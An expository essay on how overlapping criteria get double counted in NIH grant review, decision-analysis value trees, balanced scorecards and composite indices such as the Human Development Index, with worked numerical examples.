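The overall score is not a sum of the criterion scores, so addition does not cause double counting. No criterion has a stated weight, and a reviewer who notices that two criteria reward the same strength can count it once. But a reviewer may also let one impression improve several scores and then treat those scores as independent reasons for a good overall score.

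Suppose a famous name makes a reviewer score an application one point better on investigators and environment only. Based on Erosheva and colleagues' estimates, the predicted overall score improves by 0.08 points. If the name improves all five scores by a point, the predicted improvement is about 1.06 points, most of which comes through the three criteria that are not supposed to measure reputation. They calculate that a difference of 0.3 points is enough to move an application from the 15th percentile to the 20th, and NIH typically funds between 10% and 20% of applications.

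This calculation assumes that reviewers base the overall score on the criterion scores. They may instead settle on an overall score first and then fill in the criterion scores to match, like some of the teachers Sadler describes. That might help explain why the approach criterion dominates, because a flaw in the methods is an easy way to justify a poor overall score. Erosheva and colleagues do not assume either order. They also found that only 43% of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after the panel discussion recorded changes in their criterion scores, although NIH asks them to keep the two consistent.

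Scoring the criteria separately didn't remove group differences from reviewers' judgements. Erosheva and colleagues matched Black and white applicants on career stage, field and other characteristics, and found that Black applicants' preliminary overall scores were on average 0.47 points worse. Adjusting for the criterion scores reduced the gap to 0.01, because Black applicants had already received worse scores on all five criteria. Reviewer bias could produce this pattern, but so could differences in research topics, publication records or professional networks, and the study can't show which of these were responsible.

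### Why NIH shortened the list

The change began with two working groups of outside scientists and NIH staff. Their main complaint, in NIH's *Recommendations for Simplifying R01 Review Criteria* (2021), was that the criteria had become so complex and numerous that reviewers had trouble concentrating on the science. The groups also thought reviewers spent too much time on technical details that a skilled team could sort out, and were too impressed by the general reputation of applicants and institutions.

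When NIH (2023) announced the new framework, it gave complexity and reputational bias as its reasons. *Simplified Review Framework* (Caprara, Hoshaw and Steele, 2023), a presentation from a month earlier, also put the complexity and number of the criteria first. NIH did not list double counting as a reason for the change as a whole.

The working groups did worry about double counting in one narrow case. They saw that innovation was relevant to two questions, since a new theory of a disease can make a project important, while a new technique can make it more rigorous or feasible. The earlier scores fit this view, as innovation correlated almost equally with significance (0.72) and approach (0.68). The groups considered naming innovation under both of the corresponding factors, but decided against it because it would probably confuse reviewers and might give innovation too much weight.

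Instead, they proposed to make innovation a criterion only under feasibility and rigor, and to have reviewers consider under significance whether a project would create "a valuable conceptual or technical advance". This removed the second label but kept the overlap, because a new method could still improve both scores. They also kept a score from 1 to 9 for investigators and environment. NIH later changed both points.

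### One merged score and one sufficiency check

NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* applies to most research grant applications due on or after 25 January 2025. Factor 1, importance of the research, merges significance and innovation into one score from 1 to 9. Factor 2, rigor and feasibility, covers approach and some clinical trial requirements that reviewers used to consider separately. Factor 3, expertise and resources, covers investigators and environment. Reviewers don't score Factor 3, but either mark it as appropriate or identify gaps and explain them. All three factors still count towards the overall score.

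NIH couldn't drop investigators and environment, because federal regulations require reviewers to consider them, but the regulations leave the scoring to NIH. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, which represents 27 scientific societies, supported the change but pointed out that reviewers would still assess the same five criteria, "just not as five separate scores" (FASEB, 2023).

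Merging two overlapping criteria is a simple remedy because a single score can't enter a later calculation twice, but it discards some information. Significance and innovation scores correlated at 0.72 and had similar spreads (1.2 and 1.1). If the spreads were equal, the average of the two scores would keep 86% of the variance and lose the 14% that comes from differences between them. Those differences distinguish a conventional trial that settles a vital question from a clever new method for a minor one.

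On the other hand, a merged score lets reviewers count innovation only when it makes a project more important. NIH (2025) tells reviewers that a lack of innovation does not detract from a project that uses existing methods to answer a critical question. Under the old system, such a project would almost inevitably get a poor innovation score, and each reviewer had to decide how much that should count against it.

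The two scored factors still overlap a little. Factor 1, importance, includes the rigor of the earlier research behind a proposal, although rigor otherwise belongs to Factor 2. When reviewers judge feasibility, which is also part of Factor 2, they consider whether the potential for major advances makes up for uncertainty about whether the project will work. That potential can therefore raise an ambitious project's score on both factors.

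Unlike merging, the sufficiency check for Factor 3 gives a brilliant team the same mark as one that is merely good enough. A reputation above that threshold therefore doesn't directly improve the overall score, but a missing skill can still lower it. NIH doesn't allow reviewers to comment on a team they have marked as appropriate, or to praise the investigators when explaining the overall score.

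NIH also tells reviewers not to consider the team's qualifications under Factor 2. A reviewer may write under Factor 2 that a disease is too rare for a trial to find enough patients, but a comment that the team has never recruited such patients belongs under Factor 3. Whatever NIH's motive, this rule helps keep reviewers from counting one weakness twice.

However, reviewers still know who the applicants are. The old scores for investigators and environment had little effect of their own, so removing them will achieve much only if it also keeps reputation from influencing the other two factors. In *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals*, Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026) describe two relevant earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, removing names from applications halved the gap between Black and white applicants' average preliminary overall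 scores. In the other, swapping the names on 48 otherwise identical proposals made little or no difference.

### A limit instead of an average

NIH's guide also contains a new rule for the overall score. The score for importance should set a limit on the best possible overall score, because good methods and a capable team can't make an unimportant project important. Rigor, feasibility and expertise can confirm that score or make it worse. Lower scores are better, so one can write the rule as

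overall score = importance score + d, where d ≥ 0

Here d is the reviewer's penalty for any weaknesses in the other two factors. NIH leaves the size of the penalty to reviewers' judgement but tells them not to average the two factor scores.

Suppose application A scores 5 for importance and 1 for rigor and feasibility, while application B scores 2 and 4. Both average 3. Under the new rule, A can't get an overall score better than 5, but B could get a 2 if the reviewer thinks its weaknesses hardly matter. Strong methods no longer compensate for a lack of importance. This takes the pattern Eblen and colleagues found between approach and significance much further.

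The rule also limits one kind of double counting. A reviewer may give credit for the same elegant experiment several times, but the overall score still can't be better than the score for importance. If the experiment's elegance also makes the question seem more important, though, the importance score improves and allows a better overall score. A reviewer can also decide on the overall score first and then choose an importance score that permits it.

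It isn't clear that importance will now decide the order of most applications. In the old data, significance and innovation both had a median score of 3.0, and the middle half of scores for each spanned 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 points for approach. If importance scores are as close together, many applications will have similar limits, and differences in rigor and feasibility will still determine much of the order.

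### Fewer scores to learn from

Merging criteria gives applicants less specific feedback. Under the old system, an applicant with four good scores and one poor one could quickly see what to work on. An applicant who now gets a 5 for importance can't tell from the number whether reviewers thought the problem was minor or the idea was unoriginal.

NIH relies on the written critiques to fill this gap. Under its guide, reviewers must explain the basis for their scores, name the main strengths and weaknesses behind the overall score, and describe any gaps in expertise or resources. Well-written critiques can tell applicants more than a number would. The old scores were also less reliable than they seemed, because they correlated strongly and many reviewers didn't update them after changing their minds. The loss is clearer for Factor 3, where a team that only just passes doesn't learn how close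 it came to failing.

No results from the new framework appear to have been published yet. Prakash and colleagues had no such data, so in their October 2026 study they ran a thought experiment with scores from 2014 to 2016. In those years panels discussed about 56% of white applicants' proposals and 44% of Black applicants'. The researchers converted the old investigator and environment scores into a pass or a fail at various cut-offs, left the other criteria unchanged, and estimated how the gap would change.

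They did this under two assumptions about how reviewers work. In one, reviewers score all the criteria in parallel before arriving at the overall score. In the other, they score approach only after settling on the overall score. At realistic cut-offs, neither version changed the gap substantially, but giving both groups the same distribution of preliminary overall scores would have practically eliminated it.

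This is a reason to expect little from the sufficiency check alone. But because the thought experiment kept the scores for significance, innovation and approach unchanged, it couldn't show whether the new rules make reviewers pay less attention to reputation when they judge the proposal itself. Prakash and colleagues also saw no clear way to simulate the merger of significance and innovation, so its effect remains unknown.

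NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes to stop disclosing final overall scores and percentiles, even to NIH programme staff. Applicants and staff would instead learn whether an application was in the top quarter, in the second quarter or not discussed, and would still receive the critiques and the assigned reviewers' factor scores. If staff averaged those factor scores to rank applications within a category, they would be doing the calculation that NIH tells its reviewers to avoid.

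## Splitting and grouping criteria in decision analysis and business scorecards

NIH shortened its list of criteria mainly because reviewers found it too complex. Decision analysts, who help governments and companies choose between options such as reservoir sites or sewer plans, have had a theory since the 1970s about which criteria can safely be scored separately and the scores added up. They have also run experiments on how splitting one criterion into two affects the weights.

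### Building a tree of objectives

Analysts usually arrange their criteria as a tree, with the overall aim at the top. A few main objectives, such as low cost or a clean river, branch off from it, and each divides into more specific ones. Only the objectives at the tips of the branches get scores. Analysts can build the tree from the top down, by asking what each objective consists of, or from the bottom up, by listing everything that matters and sorting it into branches. The British Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials, recommends starting by asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one, which normally produces a long list quickly.

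The list of objectives then has to meet several conditions. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues collect these in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, drawing on textbooks such as Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The list should be complete, covering every important consequence of the options, and non-redundant, with no two objectives overlapping even partly. It should also be concise, and people should be able to understand and measure each objective. If the analyst intends to add up the scores, the objectives must also be preference independent.

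The French decision theorist Bernard Roy defined redundancy differently. He considered a family of criteria coherent if nobody has a reason to prefer one of two options with identical scores, and if improving an option on one criterion never makes it worse overall. A criterion is redundant only if the family would still meet both conditions without it. Two heavily overlapping criteria can therefore both stay if each measures some difference that the other misses. Roy's test removes pure duplicates but not the partial overlap that causes most double counting.

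Completeness also conflicts with conciseness, and in practice completeness tends to take priority. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues give several reasons why trees for environmental decisions grow so large. Ecologists and engineers want their own indicators included, and analysts don't like to cut an objective that somebody cares about. Some participants propose objectives to favour the option they already prefer. This tactic works only if listing more objectives on one side of a question gives that side more weight, which the splitting experiments tested.

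### Preference independence with and without correlation

Preference independence means that the trade-off between two criteria doesn't depend on a third. It can fail even when the criteria's scores are uncorrelated.

Suppose a town compares eight flood-warning systems, one for each combination of short or long notice, low or high reliability, and low or high cost. Every pair of criteria then has a correlation of zero. Long notice gives residents ten extra hours to move their belongings upstairs, and the difference between low and high cost is £50,000 a year. The extra hours are worth £100,000 a year to residents if the system is reliable, but only £10,000 if most of its alarms are false, because few people then act on them. The town should therefore pay £50,000 a year for longer notice from a reliable system but not from an unreliable one. No set of weights in a weighted sum can give both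 answers, because a weighted sum assigns the ten hours the same value whether or not the system is reliable.

The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests two simple remedies. One is to merge the dependent criteria into a single criterion that captures what people value in both. For the town, that might be the flood damage avoided. The other is to reject every option that falls below a minimum level. If the town rules out unreliable systems, it can use a single value for notice across the systems that remain.

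Analysts can also keep the criteria and change the formula. *Interacting criteria*, a short guide from the Swiss research institute PSI, mentions the Choquet integral, a kind of average that allows criteria to strengthen or weaken one another. For two criteria it is

total = min(x₁, x₂) + v × (max(x₁, x₂) − min(x₁, x₂))

Here v is the weight that the higher-scoring criterion would have on its own. Suppose an essay rubric gives organisation and flow a weight of 0.8 each on their own and 1 together, because they largely reward the same thing. An essay with 8 for organisation and 4 for flow gets 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2. Raising flow to 8 adds only 0.8 to the total, whereas it would add 2 to a plain average. The formula discounts the second reward for good structure. But somebody has to supply a weight for every combination of criteria, which means 62 numbers for six criteria, and few people could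 give them with any confidence.

Adding scores can also be sound when they correlate strongly. The department's example is a drug company that ranks new compounds by commercial value and by unmet medical need. These scores tend to rise together because a widespread and serious disease is also a large market. To check whether the company is counting the same thing twice, one can ask it to choose between two hypothetical compounds with the same cost and expected return, one of which meets a greater need. If the company prefers that one, the criteria are separate, because it must value something besides the money, perhaps its mission or its reputation among scientists.

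Suppose four compounds score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for commercial value and 3, 2, 7 and 8 for medical need. The two criteria have a correlation of 0.88, so an analyst might consider dropping medical need. A fifth compound, a cure for baldness, then scores 8 for commercial value and 2 for medical need. With equal weights, it averages 5.0 and ranks below the third compound, which averages 6.5. If the analyst had dropped medical need, the baldness cure would tie for first place. A company that cares about medical need would then have overrated the cure because of a correlation among the first four compounds.

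The department also seems too optimistic in saying that checking preference independence will reveal double counting. It reasons that anyone scoring a duplicate criterion will want to look at the scores on the original. But in its own example of double counting, a transport appraisal lists both the number of accidents avoided and their value in money, and an official could easily score each column without looking at the other. The question about the two compounds is a better test, because the scorer has to consider whether one criterion still matters when the other is held constant.

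### What splitting an objective does to its weight

The Government Analysis Function recommends swing weighting. People imagine an option that is as bad as possible on every criterion and decide which criterion they would most like to move from its worst level to its best. That swing gets 100 points. They rate the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total to get the weights. In principle, splitting an objective into finer criteria should not change its total weight. If less noise is worth 40 points, less noise by day and less at night should be worth 40 together.

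*The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports an experiment in which people weighted trees of three objectives, described with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to objectives that were described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when people judged whole options and the researchers worked out the weights from those judgements. Weber and colleagues' explanation is that an attribute comes to mind more easily when it appears on the page.

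Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, modelled the effect so that analysts could correct for it. They assume that people start by giving every attribute the same weight and then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. A simple version of this idea is

g = s(k/n) + (1 − s)t

where t is the weight the person really wants the objective to have, g is the weight they give it, k of the n attributes belong to that objective, and s is how strongly the equal starting point holds them back. Suppose someone wants an objective to have 30% of the weight and adjusts only halfway, so s is 0.5. If the objective is one attribute out of three, it gets 32%. As two attributes out of four it gets 40%, and as four out of six it gets 48%. The person's values haven't changed, and the objective may not even overlap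 with anything else in the tree.

Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting an objective can lower its weight as well as raise it. They suggested that people's answers mostly reflect the order of the attributes, not how much more one matters than another. As an extreme case, suppose someone always gives 100 points to the most important attribute, 70 to the second, 40 to the third and 10 to the fourth. With three attributes, the second gets a third of the weight. If it is split in two and both halves still rank above the old third attribute, together they get 110 of 220 points, or 50%. If both halves rank below it, they get 50 of 220 points, or 23%.

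In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, a review of the experiments, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) found five studies of splitting, all of which reported different weights for split and unsplit objectives. The bias appeared even when experimenters had told people to avoid it. Most participants were students facing imaginary decisions with only a few objectives, which could make the effect larger or smaller than in real life. Students may not think very hard about a choice that isn't theirs, but some in one experiment treated the task as arithmetic and tried to calculate their way around the bias.

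More careful questions don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) studied a method that asks people how much of one attribute they would give up for another. With 336 participants and a choice of apartments, they found that the weights depended on whether the questions compared everything with the most important attribute or with the least important one. Using both as reference points reduced the bias. The study shows that people can give different weights to the same attributes even when the list stays the same, though it didn't involve splitting.

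### Weights in real decisions

Marttunen, Belton and Lienert also looked for such biases in 61 published environmental and energy decisions, with 230 sets of weights. In the laboratory experiments on splitting, people mostly weighted all the lowest-level objectives together. In the published decisions, analysts nearly always had people weight the main objectives against one another, then the sub-objectives within each branch, and multiplied the results. If environment has 40% of the weight and water quality has half of the environment branch, water quality gets 20%. With this method, dividing a branch more finely adds to its weight only if the extra detail influences the weight of the main objective.

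Weighting the tree branch by branch seems to have its own bias, in the opposite direction. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights that the researchers could use for this comparison, objectives in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two branches had roughly the same total weight even though one contained more objectives. Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias. In their example, one branch has two sub-objectives, another has five, and all seven matter equally. The larger branch should therefore get 71% of the total weight, but someone who starts from an equal split and adjusts only halfway will give it 61%. Each of its five sub-objectives then gets 12%, while each of the two in the smaller branch gets 20%. The same reluctance to move away from equal weights can therefore favour the more detailed objective when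 people weight all the sub-objectives together, but give its parts too little weight when they work branch by branch.

The survey can't prove that the weights were wrong, because nobody knows what the participants really wanted. An objective may have a branch to itself simply because it is important and easy to measure. Cost was a main objective without subdivisions in 13 of the cases. It had an average weight of 15% as a main objective and 10% as a sub-objective, which fits the idea that position in the tree affects weight. But cost may have mattered more in some of these decisions than in others.

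Marttunen and colleagues found no sign that people give all objectives equal weight. The highest-weighted main objective got 43% on average and the lowest 15%. This is at most weak evidence against Jacobi and Hobbs's model, which predicts weights that are too close together, not equal. The survey also didn't compare an objective's weight before and after splitting it, so it neither confirms nor refutes the original splitting effect in real decisions.

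Some analysts try to prevent these biases by hiding the sub-objectives until people have weighted the main objectives. This stops people from giving an objective more weight because it has more sub-objectives, but they then have to weight abstract labels such as "environment" without knowing how much the options differ. The Government Analysis Function prefers to start with the lowest-level sub-objectives and work upwards. People compare the sub-objective with 100 points in each branch with those from the other branches. This lets them weigh concrete improvements against each other, and the weight of each improvement doesn't depend on how many other items are in its branch.

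### Grouping measures on a scorecard

Businesses encounter a similar problem when they evaluate managers. A balanced scorecard is a report that adds other measures of performance to financial results, usually under four headings: financial performance, customer relations, internal processes, and learning and growth. Like NIH's reviewers, senior managers often make an overall judgement without calculating a total, so the influence of each measure depends on how they read the scorecard.

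Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The balanced scorecard*, examined scorecards that contain both measures common to several business units and measures unique to one. Advocates of the scorecard want each unit to choose measures that suit its own strategy, so the unique measures are often the most informative. Evaluators nevertheless relied more on the common measures, and Banker, Chang and Pizzini later confirmed this result in *The Balanced Scorecard*. Common measures are presumably easier to use because they allow direct comparison. In the later study, evaluators relied more on measures linked to the unit's strategy than on common measures, but only if they had detailed information about that strategy. A measure can therefore be added to a scorecard without influencing the evaluation.

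Lipe and Salterio's 2002 follow-up, *A note on the judgmental effects of the balanced scorecard's information organization*, bears more directly on overlap. Mansour (2004), who summarised it, explains that a scorecard can contain so many measures that managers struggle to see how they relate, and that the four headings organise them. Lipe and Salterio compared evaluations based on measures grouped under the headings with evaluations based on an unorganised list of the same measures. People who saw the headings gave more moderate evaluations when several unusually good or bad results fell under a single heading, but the layout made no difference when such results were spread across the headings.

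Arithmetic doesn't explain this. Suppose a scorecard has four headings with four measures each, and a manager beats the target by 20% on all four customer measures and exactly meets the other twelve. The average is 5% above target, whether one averages all sixteen measures together or averages within each heading first. A more likely explanation is that people treat results under the same heading as related evidence and give less credit for each additional one.

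Discounting measures that share a heading corrects for double counting if, for example, customer satisfaction, repeat purchases, complaints and returns all improved because of one successful product. The discount is unfair if the manager achieved four separate things, and readers can't tell which is true from the heading alone. Still, the result suggests that an organisation that has to keep several overlapping measures can limit double counting simply by showing readers that they belong together. An explicit weight for the group would be more reliable, because otherwise each reader chooses a different discount.

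### Shortening a tree after the fact

Keeney and Raiffa proposed testing each objective by asking whether leaving it out would change the best course of action. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues point out that hardly anyone can answer this in their head. They developed relevancy analysis to make it easier, by separating how important an objective is in general from how much the available options differ on it.

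An expert answers four questions about an objective's importance, covering the values at stake, relevant laws, sensitivity to change, and an overall rating. A fifth question covers the difference between the best and worst outcomes. For the first question, the expert is instructed to ignore values that belong to other objectives, to avoid double counting. The importance and difference ratings each run from 0.25 to 1, and their product is the objective's relevancy. An objective with the highest importance but the smallest difference between options gets 0.25, which counts as moderate. An analyst can then explain to people who care deeply about clean groundwater that it may not help them choose between the plans being compared.

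In a correlation analysis, the analyst converts the options' scores on each objective to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates how closely each pair of objectives moves together across the options. According to Marttunen and colleagues, a strong positive correlation can mean that two objectives overlap, that one is a means to the other, or that they have a common cause. For example, a lake's water quality and its ecological quality overlap, while phosphorus pollution is a means by which algae take over a lake. Neglect of a sewer is a common cause of two separate harms, groundwater contamination and the sewer's collapse.

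They consider positive correlations less interesting than negative ones, because moving weight between two objectives that rise and fall together hardly changes the ranking. That is true, but double counting concerns the pair's combined weight. If both objectives conflict with a third, such as cost, including both can shift a good deal of weight away from cost, and moving weight between the two will not restore it.

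The researchers tried their methods on two completed decisions. The first concerned wastewater near Zurich, where ten stakeholders had evaluated 13 options on 19 objectives. Of the 153 correlations, 15 were above 0.8. Four objectives correlated at 0.9 or more with one another: few pipe failures, enough drainage capacity, few infections from direct contact with wastewater, and little space for treatment units on people's property. The space objective has little to do with pipe failures in meaning. The objectives were correlated partly because the original analysts had built the options from packages of measures, which produced groups of plans that did well or badly on several objectives at once. A plan with central treatment and neglected pipes would need no space on people's property but would still have pipe failures. Adding a few such plans would weaken the correlation without changing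 what either objective means.

Having fewer options than objectives seriously limits a statistical analysis of the objectives. Marttunen and colleagues warn that adding or removing an option can then change the results, and that a correlation doesn't prove a real relationship. They found it difficult to decide from the statistics alone which objectives to keep or drop.

They therefore removed six of the 19 objectives, choosing ones with low relevance or little effect on the ranking. The three best options stayed in the same order for seven stakeholders. For one stakeholder the first and second options swapped places, and for two others the third and fourth did. The six objectives removed included the quality of management, unnecessary road works and energy use, but only one of the four strongly correlated objectives. The result supports removing objectives that make little difference. It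 provides little evidence on whether analysts can safely merge those that correlate.

The researchers also kept the stakeholders' original weights and rescaled them to add up to 100%, so the analysis doesn't show how people would have weighted the 13 objectives if they had seen only those. If the splitting experiments are right, the weights might have been different. A single engineer supplied the relevancy ratings, and none of the stakeholders took part in the new analysis.

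In the second case, Finnish planners had assessed 48 river basins for the risk that new peat extraction would pose to water. The researchers started from an early list of 16 objectives. No correlation exceeded 0.8, and relevancy analysis identified two candidates for removal, flood risk and waterfowl hunting. It is encouraging that the planners had already dropped both, although the consultant who answered the questions had worked on the original study and may have remembered the decision. No other objectives looked dispensable, so a tree of 16 isn't necessarily too large.

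### How many criteria

Official guidance is vague about how many criteria to use, probably with good reason. The Department for Communities and Local Government advises using as few criteria as a well-founded decision allows, but sets no fixed limit. It considers six to twenty typical and accepts more than a hundred for something like a nuclear waste site. It says grouping is particularly helpful from about eight criteria, and the Government Analysis Function suggests considering a tree when there are more than about seven. These thresholds concern how to organise the criteria and don't imply that adding an eighth makes the decision worse.

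The number of criteria on a topic can act as a weight when nobody sets weights explicitly. Someone who scans a table with five rows about the environment and one about cost may conclude that the environment matters five times as much. The department therefore advises officials who present such a table to remove marked mismatches between the number of criteria on a topic and the topic's likely importance.

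Practice roughly matches the official range. The 61 trees that Marttunen and colleagues surveyed had between 3 and 51 objectives at their tips, with a median of 13. In trees with more than 15 objectives, 71% of the objectives had a weight of 5% or less, compared with 3% in trees with up to five. Much of this is unavoidable, since the average weight among 20 objectives is 5% however they are weighted. It is more worrying that in three decisions with 17 to 27 objectives, the five to eight least important ones together weighed as much as the most important one. The participants may have wanted that, but the minor objectives could also have outweighed a major one without anyone noticing.

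None of this supports a particular number of objectives. In the Swiss case, 13 objectives produced almost the same ranking as 19, but that depended on which six the researchers removed. Shortening a list with relevancy analysis also requires five answers for every objective, and Marttunen, Haag and colleagues acknowledge that this can take more effort than the shorter list saves.

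## Stated weights and actual influence in composite indices

A composite index combines many indicators into one number for a country or a university. Its makers usually have no client who can tell them, as a decision analyst's client can, how much of one objective they would give up for another, so they choose the weights themselves or ask experts to divide 100 points among the indicators. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) examined six indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that the published weights often poorly reflected how much each indicator influenced the results.

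### The correlation ratio

Their measure of an indicator's influence is the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson described in 1905. For an indicator xᵢ and an index y, it is

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

E[y | xᵢ] is the average index score of countries with a given value of the indicator. To estimate the ratio, one plots the index against the indicator, fits a smooth curve, and divides the variance of the curve's heights by the variance of the index. The result is the share of the index's variance that fixing the indicator would remove, on average. If life expectancy has a ratio of 0.8, the variance of the index among countries with the same life expectancy is, on average, a fifth of the overall variance.

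When the curve is a straight line, the ratio is just the squared correlation between the indicator and the index. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who adds up staff members' scores for publications, teaching and administration. The scores have equal weights and a variance of 1. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications with neither. The sum has a variance of 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4, so the ratios are

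publications: 1² / 4.4 = 0.227

teaching: (1 + 0.7)² / 4.4 = 0.657

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a researcher complaining that the dean values teaching three times as much as publications. Administration has the same ratio as teaching.

That complaint is only partly fair. One extra point for publications still raises the total by the same amount as one extra point for teaching. The ratio for teaching is high because people who teach well also tend to score well on administration, and the ratio counts the influence of both. The ratio for administration does too, so the three ratios add up to 1.54, unlike the variance shares described earlier, which always add up to 1.

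Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, separate an indicator's own influence from the part it shares with other indicators. They predict each indicator from the others and calculate how much of the index's variance the unpredicted part explains. In the dean's case, teaching explains 66% of the variance, but 54 percentage points of that come from its correlation with administration, and only 12 are its own. Publications keep their whole 23%. They have about a third of teaching's influence if the shared part is counted and about twice teaching's influence if it is not, so an indicator's "actual influence" depends a good deal on whether the shared part is included.

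Unequal variances can distort influence even when the scores are uncorrelated. If publications had seven times the variance of each of the other two scores, with no correlation among the three, publications would account for seven ninths of the variance in the total. Index makers often rescale each indicator to run from 0 to 1, which equalizes their ranges but not their variances.

### A development index and a university ranking

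The table shows the results for the 2009 Human Development Index, using the 142 countries with complete data, and for the 2008 Times Higher Education Supplement world university ranking. The last column gives each ratio divided by the sum of the ratios for that index, for comparison with the weight.

| Indicator | Stated weight | Correlation ratio | Share of summed ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human Development Index** | | | |
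| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
| GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| **University ranking** | | | |
| Academics' opinions | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Employers' opinions | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| Citations per faculty member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| Staff-to-student ratio | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |
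| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |

In the development index, enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but practically the same influence. The four indicators have correlations between 0.70 and 0.81, so each puts the countries in much the same order. Paruolo and colleagues conclude that the weights are "little more than cosmetic". That fairly describes their effect on the ranking, but the weights still matter to a government that wants to improve its score, because raising life expectancy by a tenth of the scale earns three times as many points as raising enrolment by the same amount.

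The university ranking differs because its indicators have an average correlation of only 0.24. Employers' opinions have half the weight of the staff-to-student ratio but more than twice the influence, presumably because employers and academics admire many of the same universities. Together, the two opinion surveys have half the weight and about 61% of the summed ratios.

For each indicator in an index, Paruolo and colleagues divide its weight by the largest weight, and its correlation ratio by that of the indicator with the largest weight. They summarise the index by the largest gap between the two results. For enrolment, the results are 0.33 and 0.96, a gap of 0.63. The largest gap in the university ranking is 0.42, for employers' opinions. The largest gap in a rival ranking from Shanghai Jiao Tong University is 0.36, so they judge that ranking more consistent with its declared targets.

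Some of these gaps come from the measure itself. If indicators are uncorrelated and equally spread, the correlation ratio is proportional to the square of the weight, so an indicator with half the largest weight should have a quarter of the largest ratio. The staff-to-student ratio has half the weight of academics' opinions and 26% of their correlation ratio, very close to the 25% that squaring would produce, so its low share needn't indicate a problem with the data. Squaring can't explain the results for enrolment or employers' opinions, which have more influence than their weights suggest.

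A small gap between stated weights and actual influence does not prove that an index avoids double counting. An index that gave equal weight to three copies of the same indicator would have a gap of zero. The 2010 version of the Human Development Index, which gave equal weight to health, education and income and multiplied them, had a largest gap of only 0.07. Paruolo and colleagues found that a plain average would have been just as balanced, because the three parts had similar variances and covariances.

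### Searching for better weights

If the published weights don't give the intended influence, one can try to work backwards. For straight-line relationships, Paruolo and colleagues prove that exactly one set of weights hits a given target, provided that negative weights are allowed:

w = Σ⁻¹g / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹g)

Σ is the table of the indicators' variances and covariances. Each entry of g is an indicator's intended correlation with the index (up to a common factor) multiplied by its standard deviation, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. If the dean wants the three scores to have equal influence, the formula gives publications 46% of the weight and teaching and administration 27% each. This is close to what she would get by averaging teaching and administration first and then giving that average half of the total weight.

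Becker and colleagues extended the idea to curved relationships, for which no exact formula exists. Their program starts with a set of trial weights, calculates the correlation ratios, divides them by their sum and compares the results with the stated weights, which are assumed to express what the makers intended. It then adjusts the trial weights repeatedly to minimize the sum of the squared differences.

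The method worked well for an index of how much water European landscapes can retain. Its five indicators had equal weights and correlated only weakly, but the slope of the land had more than three times the influence of seepage into groundwater. Lowering the weight of slope from 20% to 10%, raising that of seepage to 29% and adjusting the other three made all five equally influential.

When indicators are strongly correlated, it may be impossible to give each one its intended influence without using a negative weight. Suppose an index has two equally spread indicators with a correlation of 0.8, and the second should have half the influence of the first. If the second has a weight of zero, the index consists entirely of the first, but the second still correlates with it at 0.8. The second therefore has a correlation ratio of 0.64, against 1 for the first, which is more than the intended half.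 The only way to reduce its influence further is to subtract it from the index, and the formula gives weights of 1.27 and −0.27.

The same reasoning shows why no positive weights could have made the indicators' influence match their stated weights in the 2009 Human Development Index. Every pair of indicators correlated at 0.70 or more, so any positively weighted average of them must correlate at least that strongly with enrolment. Enrolment's correlation ratio therefore can't fall below 0.70², or 0.49. Since no ratio can exceed 1, enrolment will always have at least about half the influence of the strongest indicator, but its stated weight was a third of the largest.

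Paruolo and colleagues tried the calculation on five indices, and four of them needed negative weights. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, in which some parts correlate negatively. Two of its equally weighted parts, sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world", had ratios of 0.64 and 0.06. Changing their weights to 0.16 and 0.41, and adjusting the other three, would have given the intended influence.

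A negative weight is hard to defend in public. Becker and colleagues examined the Resource Governance Index, which scores 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and mining. The index gives reporting practices a weight of 0.4, and the legal setting, safeguards and the wider political environment 0.2 each. The search matched each component's actual influence to its stated weight by using weights of 1.30 for reporting, 0.12 for the legal setting, −0.46 for safeguards and 0.05 for the environment. Under these new weights, a country that improved its safeguards and changed nothing else would lose points.

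When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the program gave almost all the weight to reporting and none to the other three parts. They suggest that the index could drop those parts, because the correlations already carry their information into the total. But South Africa would fall 31 places under these weights and Algeria would rise 18, so the other parts evidently contain information about these countries that reporting does not.

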